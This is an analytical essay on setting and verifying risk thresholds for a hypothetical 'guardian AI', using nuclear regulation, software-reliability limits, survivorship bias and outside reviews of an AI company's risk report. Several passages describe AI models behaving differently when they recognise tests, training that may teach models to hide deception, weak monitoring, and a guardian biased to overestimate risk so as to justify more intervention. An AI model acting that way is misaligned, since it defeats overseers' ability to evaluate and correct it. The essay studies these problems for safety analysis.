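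The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear accidents on a severity scale but doesn't publish a historical database of them, as Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette complained in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). Researchers therefore have to compile their own. Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé reconstructed a record for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) and found that the world had a 14 per cent chance of an accident at the top level of the scale in five randomly chosen years. They warned that the results depend on a fuzzy definition of "accident". Sornette, Maillart and Kröger used a database of 99 events and concluded that analysts underestimate the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. Those costs include lost production, so the result doesn't directly test core damage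 estimates.

Some nuclear experts think the world's accident history can't give a probability for any particular plant, because every reactor is unique. This argument has some merit, since operators also make changes after each accident. But anyone could use it to excuse any record, however bad.

All these disagreements are about a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, for which there are 19,000 reactor-years of data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compares core damage frequencies across generations of reactors to show how safety has improved, but operating experience can hardly test the figures for the newest designs. If 100 new reactors ran for 30 years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.003 at a rate of 1 in a million per reactor-year and 0.06 at 1 in 50,000, so there would most likely be none in either case.

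### How far testing can go

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and has passed $n$ trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing by experience alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million years without the event. The world's reactors could together accumulate that many reactor-years in about 6,800 years. Because there is only one civilization, showing the same for a risk to civilization would take the full 3 million years, which is at least ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

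The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied similar reasoning to software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours is one failure in about 114,000 years. Someone who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, including good development practice, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof, could add some confidence but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

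HSE thanked Littlewood as one of its advisers in its 1992 document on tolerability. For safety software, HSE adopted a ceiling of about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Running 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure. At Sizewell B, engineers backed up the computerized shutdown system with a simpler one that used no software.

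The ceiling would seriously constrain a guardian AI. If the guardian faces ten situations a year in which a mistake could cause a catastrophe, and it fails once in 10,000 of them, its errors alone create a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. To reduce this to 1 in a million, it could fail only once in 10 million situations. Showing that by testing would take 30 million trials without a failure, with no changes to the guardian during testing.

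Computer-checked proofs are much more practical now than in 1993, and a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those nobody tested. But somebody has to write the specification, and "do not cause a catastrophe" is hard to state in code. Touzet and colleagues want researchers to develop AI whose safety they can verify this way. They point out that current models come from an opaque training process, so developers have no complete description of how the models work.

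### When the argument itself is wrong

If testing can't reach the required level, the case for safety has to rest on an argument, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure, $r$, applies only if its argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and $c$ the chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then

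$$(1-f)\,r + f\,c$$

Suppose that $f$ and $c$ are both 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This result depends on both the probability of a flaw and the probability of catastrophe if there is one. If the probability of catastrophe were one in a billion even when the argument failed, the flaw would make no difference.

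A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument that exploding stars show the Brookhaven collider to be safe has around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent. Good physicists have made such errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

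The possibility that an argument is wrong matters most when the probability it claims is smallest. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the total probability of disaster would be $10^{-12}$, and the $10^{-40}$ would add nothing noticeable to it.

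An error in a risk estimate could also mean that the true risk is lower. That possibility matters for an estimate of 30 per cent, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They say there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to be disastrous. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that their correction is right, a reader should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

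The weak point is $c$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is often little more than a guess. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments was seriously flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. As a physicist might reply, most speculative disasters probably would not happen even if the argument against them were flawed. But this is a judgement about speculative disasters in general, and physicists have no special expertise in it.

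### What survivors can learn from the past

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, explains why the long survival of the Earth or of humanity is an unreliable check on such arguments. Nobody can discover an extinction in their own past, so survivors see a biased sample of history.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets with intelligent life, half suffer a huge asteroid impact over some long period, and only one in ten of those still has observers at the end. Observers then remain on 500 planets that had no impact and 50 that had one. If they look back, those on only 50 of the 550 planets, or 9 per cent, will find an impact, though the true figure was 50 per cent. If an impact always killed everyone, no observers would find one, no matter how often impacts happened.

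This problem affected the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the case had relied on the Earth's survival without correcting for the fact that observers can only live on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument by considering when planets form. If cosmic disasters were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected bound for accelerators was reassuring, at less than 1 in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed argument.

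Philosophers disagree about how serious the bias is. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival is still evidence of safety. Someone who has survived 100 rounds of Russian roulette should suspect that the gun isn't loaded, even though they could not have observed their own death. This seems right as far as it goes, because surviving that long is more likely if the gun is empty. The two views differ on whether to treat one's own existence as something that might not have happened, and there is no consensus on that.

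Some evidence avoids survivorship bias. The Moon's craters record impacts that harmed no observers, and biologists can study the extinction rates of other mammals. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their upper bound on natural extinction agreed with those rates, and they thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change the bound much. Neither approach helps with risks from new technology. No other species has engineered a virus or built an advanced AI, and humanity's survival so far would be weak evidence about either risk even without this bias.

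### A guardian that does its own estimating

All this makes it difficult for a guardian AI to establish that the risk is below its threshold. Let $t$ be 1 in a million, and suppose that the guardian's model of the world gives a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100 a year. An honest estimate is

$$\hat{p} \approx 10^{-7} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 10^{-5}$$

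or ten times the threshold. The rule therefore tells the guardian to keep intervening. It can close another laboratory and cut the model's own figure to 1 in 100 million, but $\hat{p}$ will hardly move, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The guardian will never stop. If it ignores that chance, it will stop too early and with far too much confidence.

Designers could avoid the first outcome by allowing an intervention only if it reduces $\hat{p}$ by some minimum amount. Under that rule, the guardian in the example would do better to check its model than to close the laboratory. Designers could also set $t$ no lower than the lowest level anyone can demonstrate, though that level might be alarmingly high.

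A guardian's errors in estimating risk are hard to detect. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 days can check how many were wet. A guardian that announces a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe for the year will almost certainly see no catastrophe, whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. If it has just closed 50 laboratories, it can credit the closures for the quiet year. Because a high estimate permits further action, a guardian with even a slight preference for acting also has a reason to estimate high. A company that wants to keep its plant open has a reason to estimate low, but regulators know how to look for that bias.

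The guardian's estimate of the risk that it will itself cause a catastrophe is the least trustworthy of its estimates. Any defect in its judgement that might lead it to cause a catastrophe could also lead it to overlook the defect. This is a common-cause failure, because the guardian relies on the same judgement both to act and to detect its own defects.

### What outside reviewers have established about AI

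Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed arguments by an AI company that its models pose little catastrophic risk. Its analysis of misalignment (harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend) resembles an event tree. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm. Reactor analysts would put frequencies on these branches instead of describing their likelihood in words.

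The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

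The reviewers' reliance on the models' limited capabilities is a concern because testers are losing the ability to measure those limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models the report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR used trends and other information to conclude that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

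Tests for misalignment have a different defect, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) warned that models may have noticed they were being tested, which would weaken the results. Anthropic lists the same problem among its report's limitations. The rule that $n$ clean trials give a bound of $3/n$ assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use, as a diesel generator does. If a model doesn't, even a million clean trials might be very weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

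MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, applies the distinction between evident and hidden failures to AI. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to hide deception, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer also knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

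More access has helped reviewers but has not settled whether the probability of catastrophe is very small. In November METR examined Anthropic's data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the judgement on trust.

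Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that most of the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that it is hard to put a confident bound on that risk even for the next few months. Stuart Russell's proposed limit is 1 in 100 million a year. Skilled reviewers with privileged access can currently support only a best guess that the risk is "low", which is far from showing that it meets such a limit.

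### Margins, precursors, second opinions and layers

Engineers' most familiar way of coping with uncertain estimates is to add a conservative margin, such as assuming that the generator fails twice as often as the data suggest. This works well against errors in the inputs, but Ord and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. The Castle Bravo designers left out a reaction, and using pessimistic values for the ones they included would not have revealed it. For a guardian, it also isn't clear which direction is conservative, because a high $\hat{p}$ leads to unnecessary interventions and a low one leads it to stop too soon.

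Data on precursors are more useful. At the Lewis group's suggestion, the NRC began in 1979 to study incidents that could have led to core damage and to calculate how likely each had been to do so. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. NRC staff put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. If such events happen more often than an assessment predicts, the assessment is wrong, and regulators can discover this before a meltdown happens. Outsiders could check a guardian's forecasts of laboratory escapes in the same way. Survivors can also observe near misses, so the selection problem is smaller, though a good record on small accidents doesn't prove that the model is right about the very largest.

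Independent estimates could in principle support the smallest probabilities. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case for the Large Hadron Collider this way. They first argued that black holes would decay. If that was wrong, stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth. The case depended on the survival of dense stars only if that was wrong too.

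But if only 1 in 20 of the flaws is common to both arguments, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 20,000, just as with the generators. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because the programmers found the same things difficult. AI systems trained on similar data may well share even more mistakes. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which is itself about Claude models. The review may catch errors, but it can hardly count as an independent estimate. A second guardian built by the same company would have the same problem.

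With defence in depth, safety depends less on any estimate being right. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Regulators had required the building without first showing how often a core would melt. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements like this one.

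For a guardian, such requirements might include a power switch that people control and physical limits on the machinery it can command. Justifying these does not require an accurate value of $\hat{p}$, but they would have to be separate from the guardian in practice as well as on the design diagram. A switch that works only when the guardian's own software reports a fault will fail along with that software.

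## Adding risk up over time and counting the harm the guardian does

A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage has about a 0.6 per cent chance of such an accident over a 60-year life. A yearly limit suits a reactor because its working life is short and roughly known. Civilization has no planned end, so a yearly risk that looks negligible can add up to a very large one.

### What a yearly rate adds up to

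If a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ every year, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 per cent | 1 in 22,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 37 per cent | effectively zero |
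| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 37 per cent |

Britain's individual-risk limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. A civilization with the same annual risk of ending would have only about a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given century, but it would probably not last 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began farming.

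Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that a civilization facing any constant yearly risk has zero probability of surviving forever. It has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough.

The formula can also be too pessimistic if nobody knows the true risk. Suppose experts think annual risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely. The average is about 1 in 20,000, and at that rate civilization would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. But if the lower figure is right, the chance is 37 per cent, so the overall chance is about half that, or 18 per cent. An average of the kind the NRC uses for reactors is therefore correct for next year but much too pessimistic for the distant future.

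### Constant limits, total budgets and falling limits

Designers who care about the long run could limit the total risk, or make the yearly limit stricter as time passes. Here are examples of each, beside a constant limit:

| Rule | Limit in year 1 | Limit in year 1,000 | Highest permitted chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63 per cent |
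| Budget of 1 per cent over 10,000 years, spent evenly | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 per cent |
| Limit that starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1 per cent a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 230 million | 1 per cent |

A risk budget lets people take more risk in some years than in others. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used one in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) to derive a monthly risk limit for AI companies. In its worked example, building AI that outperforms top experts carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover if done at full speed, and regulation could cut this to about 40 per cent. The group converted the 40 per cent to an average of roughly 1 per cent per company per month, assuming three companies. If each ran this risk for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42 per cent. The group called the limit "enormously high" and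 based it on what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. The example shows how to turn a total into a rate, but it gives no reason to think the total is tolerable.

Suppose a civilization has a risk budget of 1 per cent for 10,000 years, uses up 0.9 percentage points of it in the first century and survives. It now has the same prospects as a civilization that took no risk, so it is hard to explain why it should be restricted to the remaining 0.1 for the next 9,900 years. But if each generation starts again with a fresh 1 per cent, the budget doesn't limit total risk in the long run.

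Falling limits avoid this. If each year's limit is $b$ times the limit of the year before, and the first is $t_1$, the total over all future time is about

$$\frac{t_1}{1-b}$$

Eubanks calls $1/(1-b)$ the "years at risk". When $b$ is 0.99, this is 100, so an infinite future carries the same total risk as 100 years at the starting level. Lowering the limit gradually gives people time to make dangerous technologies safer. But after about 460 years the limit drops below 1 in a million a year, which is Ord's estimate of the risk from supervolcanoes alone, so a guardian AI could no longer meet it just by controlling people.

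A falling limit also requires a guardian to keep improving. Eubanks argued that a single system, which can't rely on spare copies of itself, has to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings. He also argued that this strategy runs into trouble when the system can modify itself. Goertzel's Nanny is meant to avoid most self-modification, so its designers could not easily hold it to such a limit.

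The alternative is to make copies. In Eubanks's example, someone stores data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year, adds one more drive every year and replaces any that fail. The data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. Settlements on other planets might protect civilization in a similar way, but only against dangers that strike them independently. If a single event has any constant chance of destroying every copy, the probability of lasting forever is zero again.

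Designers need not insist on a limit that leaves some chance of surviving forever. Suppose the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 in the first year, 1 in 20,000 in the second, 1 in 30,000 in the third and so on. This limit falls too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever if the risk stays at the limit, but the total permitted chance of catastrophe in the first million years is only about 0.14 per cent.

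### State risks and transition risks

A yearly rate best describes a danger that continues for as long as a situation lasts, which Bostrom called a state risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Building the first AI that is much more capable than people may be such a step.

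A yearly threshold handles transition risks badly. A technology might carry a one-off 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when people first use it, then permanently remove a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. After ten years it would have removed as much risk as it added, but a guardian with a threshold of 1 in a million a year would forbid it. The guardian could also meet the threshold by spreading the transition over 1,000 years, which would bring the average risk down to 1 in a million a year. The total transition risk would be the same, and the old yearly risk would continue throughout.

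Slowing everything down can therefore increase the total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If a government freezes technology at a level that carries some risk, a catastrophe is eventually certain. If more advanced technology would be safer, faster progress lowers the total risk, because people spend less time at the dangerous stage. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero.

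The simple model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safer, as its authors acknowledge. They argue on economic grounds that a richer society would choose to spend more on safety, but that relies on sensible policy. The result also assumes that every technology speeds up together, whereas a guardian could do better by speeding up vaccines and delaying tools for engineering viruses. Faster progress may not reduce transition risks at all if people take the same dangerous steps sooner.

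Freezing technology could still work for a long time if the frozen state were safe enough. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 in a billion a year, the total risk over a million years would be only 0.1 per cent.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how state and transition risks can together make a limit unachievable. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Pausing development stops the transition risk while the pause lasts, but the models already in use keep creating state risk. The company must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling, and it can be at most 12 months late, because after that a rival might overtake it.

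In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would exceed the ceiling by a factor of about 57 without added protection, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about three months and the full reduction takes about 17. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

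### Precautions that create new dangers

Safety precautions can be hazardous themselves. The principles included with *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, British HSE guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, distinguish between moving an existing danger and creating a different one. An extractor fan that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but exposes people outside to the same fumes, so the employer has to subtract the added risk to those people from the fan's benefit.

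When a safety measure creates a different hazard, the principles treat that hazard separately. "Scaffold fans" jut out from scaffolding to protect passers-by from falling objects, but the scaffolders who put them up may fall. The employer should provide the fans and also make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. If putting up the fans would still be more dangerous than leaving passers-by unprotected, the employer shouldn't do it. HSE also expects an operator who adds equipment to an old plant to weigh the danger of installing it against its benefits over the plant's remaining life.

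HSE's more recent guidance, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, gives the example of a firm that stores a chemical in drums instead of in bulk. This makes people off site safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger. The firm must count this added risk, but only to the extent that it controls the risk. That limit is reasonable in Britain, because someone else is usually legally responsible for the risks the firm doesn't control. For a guardian AI, it would be a dangerous loophole. If closing laboratories drove some researchers to work in secret, the guardian could leave their accidents out of its calculation because it didn't control them.

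Policy analysts distinguish the target risk, which a precaution is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the precaution creates. *Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects American cases in which efforts to protect health or the environment backfired. Controls on air pollution produced hazardous solid waste, and bans on dangerous chemicals led companies to use riskier substitutes. These cases show that countervailing risks are common enough to look for, but not that protection usually fails. Agencies with a single mission are especially likely to miss them. Wiener (2020) described a shift in risk management towards considering several risks at once. A guardian with only one job would be an extreme case of the older single-risk approach.

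The same problem arises with global dangers. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but keeping them ready could also make nuclear war more likely, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. If keeping them ready raised the yearly chance of a civilization-ending war by 1 in 50 million, about twice the yearly chance of an impact large enough to threaten humanity, it would do more harm than good even if the explosives could stop every such asteroid.

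Repression may create dangers of its own. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and a guardian that watched everyone constantly would be a natural target for such hatred.

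### Adding the guardian to the total

Every catastrophe counts the same here whether a laboratory or the guardian causes it, so the probabilities can simply go into one sum. Let $r$ be the yearly risk without a guardian, $e$ the share of that risk that the guardian prevents, and $g$ the guardian-caused risk, including attacks that the guardian provokes and fails to stop. When all the probabilities are small, the total is

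$$r(1-e) + g$$

Suppose that $r$ is 2 in 1,000, close to the yearly equivalent of Ord's estimate. The guardian prevents 99 per cent of it and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The total is then

$$\frac{2}{1{,}000} \times 0.01 + \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1.2}{10{,}000}$$

The chance of catastrophe in a century falls from 18 per cent to 1.2 per cent, which is a very good result. But five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the guardian, so further work on laboratories can remove at most a sixth of it.

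Greater powers could easily make matters worse. To prevent 99.9 per cent of $r$, the guardian might need access to every computer, or the ability to use force anywhere without permission. Any mistake or takeover would then do more damage. For illustration, assume that each tenfold cut in the risk the guardian fails to prevent raises $g$ tenfold:

| Share prevented | Remaining outside risk, per 100,000 a year | Guardian-caused risk, per 100,000 a year | Total, per 100,000 a year |
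|---|---|---|---|
| None (no guardian) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 98 per cent | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.2 | 100 | 100.2 |

The best of these guardians prevents 98 per cent of the outside risk. Raising prevention from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the outside risk by 1.8 chances in 100,000 but adds 90 chances in 100,000 of harm from the guardian itself.

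The relationship between power and $g$ in the table is invented, and the real one is unlikely to be so regular. Some improvements would raise $e$ without adding much to $g$, such as better vaccines or sensors that detect a leak. Greater competence might even reduce the guardian's errors. What matters for each new power is whether it prevents more risk than it creates:

$$r \times \Delta e > \Delta g$$

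Suppose the designers leave out $g$ and set the threshold at 1 in 100,000 a year. The guardian that prevents 99 per cent of the outside risk calculates that 2 in 100,000 remain, which is above the threshold, so it takes the extra powers. It then calculates a risk of 2 in a million and stops, but the true total has risen from 12 to about 100 in 100,000. If the threshold were 1 in a million, the guardian wouldn't stop at that point, because the risk it calculates would still be too high.

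Counting $g$ is necessary but not sufficient. In this example, no guardian can get the total much below 9 in 100,000, so a guardian following the simple threshold rule with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would keep intervening indefinitely. The rule needs a second condition, that the intervention lowers the total with $g$ included. This is close to HSE's rule for scaffold fans.

The guardian would also sometimes have to give powers back. In the table, moving from 99 to 98 per cent prevention lowers the total, even though more outside risk remains. Industrial practice offers little help here, because HSE expects operators to relax safety measures only exceptionally, for example when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than people thought. This is sensible for a guard rail, which does almost no harm by staying in place, but a guardian's powers add to $g$ every year it holds them.

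The equation also shows how much the limits of testing matter. In the earlier example, HSE's ceiling for safety software implied a $g$ of 1 in 1,000 a year. If $r$ is 2 in 1,000 and designers can't show better reliability than that, they can claim only that the guardian roughly halves the risk.

### Harms that fall short of catastrophe

If the total risk is the same, a catastrophe threshold doesn't distinguish between a guardian that mostly inspects laboratories and one that keeps the whole world under curfew. A curfew that lasted forever and left people unable to run their own affairs might count as wrecking civilization, in which case its probability would belong in $g$. A curfew that lasted 100 years wouldn't count, even though most of the people under it would never know life without it.

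The calculation also leaves out smaller injustices. Suppose 1 person in 10 million is planning mass destruction, and a surveillance system flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 person in 100,000 each year. Out of 8.2 billion people, it flags 820 plotters and 82,000 innocent people, about 100 for every plotter. If the guardian detains everyone flagged, it makes more than 8 million wrongful arrests over a century. None of these arrests affects $r$, $e$ or $g$ unless the anger they cause leads to an attack.

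HSE's remit is also narrow. It deals with risks to people and notes that protecting them can conflict with protecting the environment, which other British regulators handle. A guardian could have an equally narrow goal if other institutions were strong enough to defend what the goal leaves out. Their job is harder if the guardian can overrule them, and harder still under surveillance, because people who think everything they say is recorded are less likely to organize opposition or report the guardian's mistakes. These difficulties strengthen the case for a separate limit on what the guardian may do to people.

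### When a dangerous guardian may be worth having

If the outside risk is high enough, even a guardian with a large $g$ can lower the total risk, and rejecting it as too dangerous would then leave people less safe. For example, a guardian might have a $g$ of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the earlier figure and 1,000 times a threshold of 1 in a million. If it prevents 99 per cent of an outside risk of 2 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe in a century falls from 18 per cent to about 10 per cent.

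Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a medical comparison to make a similar argument for building superintelligent AI. A patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying on any given day, but the risk accumulates, so a dangerous operation may be the better choice. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they might live 1,400, because it could cure ageing. If launching it carries a chance $x$ of killing everyone, average life expectancy rises as long as

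$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In *Superintelligence*, he had judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of creating it, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*. Once ordinary deaths count as part of the danger of waiting, waiting looks much worse.

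The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. A guardian AI that only prevents catastrophes would add much less. If people otherwise had a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, an outside risk of 2 in 1,000 a year would shorten the average remaining life from 40 years to about 37. The guardian, with a total risk of 1.2 in 10,000 a year, would restore nearly all of the difference. On Bostrom's test, this would justify a one-off risk of about 7 per cent from switching the guardian on.

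Even 7 per cent seems too high to many people who care about future generations, since a failed launch would deprive humanity of its whole future. Average life expectancy is also an odd thing to maximize, because a policy that killed most people and gave the rest enormously long lives could pass the same test. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances.

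The argument for a dangerous guardian is stronger when the guardian is temporary. It is worth keeping only while the risk it prevents, $r \times e$, is greater than $g$. With a $g$ of 1 in 1,000, it should be shut down once $r$ falls to about 1 in 1,000. But nobody can observe $r$ while a guardian is reducing the risk, so this test depends on an estimate of what would happen without it. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but the date has to be fairly soon. Goertzel allowed the Nanny up to 200 years. Over that time, a $g$ of 1 in 1,000 adds up to an 18 per cent chance that the guardian itself causes a catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent over 20 years.

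## Who may set the number

Almost everyone who lives under the guardian threshold will have had no part in choosing it. Nuclear regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. They, rather than Parliament or Congress, wrote the tolerability figures for reactors, and much of the figures' authority comes from how widely the regulators consulted.

### The Sizewell B and Hinkley Point inquiries

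In a British public inquiry, an inspector hears evidence on a project, lets objectors question the developer's witnesses and reports to the minister who will decide. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, ran the Sizewell B reactor inquiry, which sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. He concluded that the public had too little information to understand how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulated nuclear safety. His 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk as a first step, so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them.

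HSE later acknowledged that this was a new attitude. Until then, people had mostly left questions about the size of industrial risks to experts. Many experts thought the figures too uncertain and difficult for the public, and some said openly that discussing them would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE published its document in February 1988, invited comments and printed all of them that November. Michael Barnes then examined the document at the Hinkley Point inquiry and broadly accepted it as clear and accurate. The 1992 revision took account of the comments and of both inquiries.

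In that revision, HSE wrote that the people exposed to a risk, not only experts, should have the final say on whether it is tolerable. A dam endangers those who live near it and mostly benefits people further away, and a policy can reduce risk now by passing it to a later generation. HSE thought a country should settle such questions the way it settles other large transfers of benefits and burdens, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

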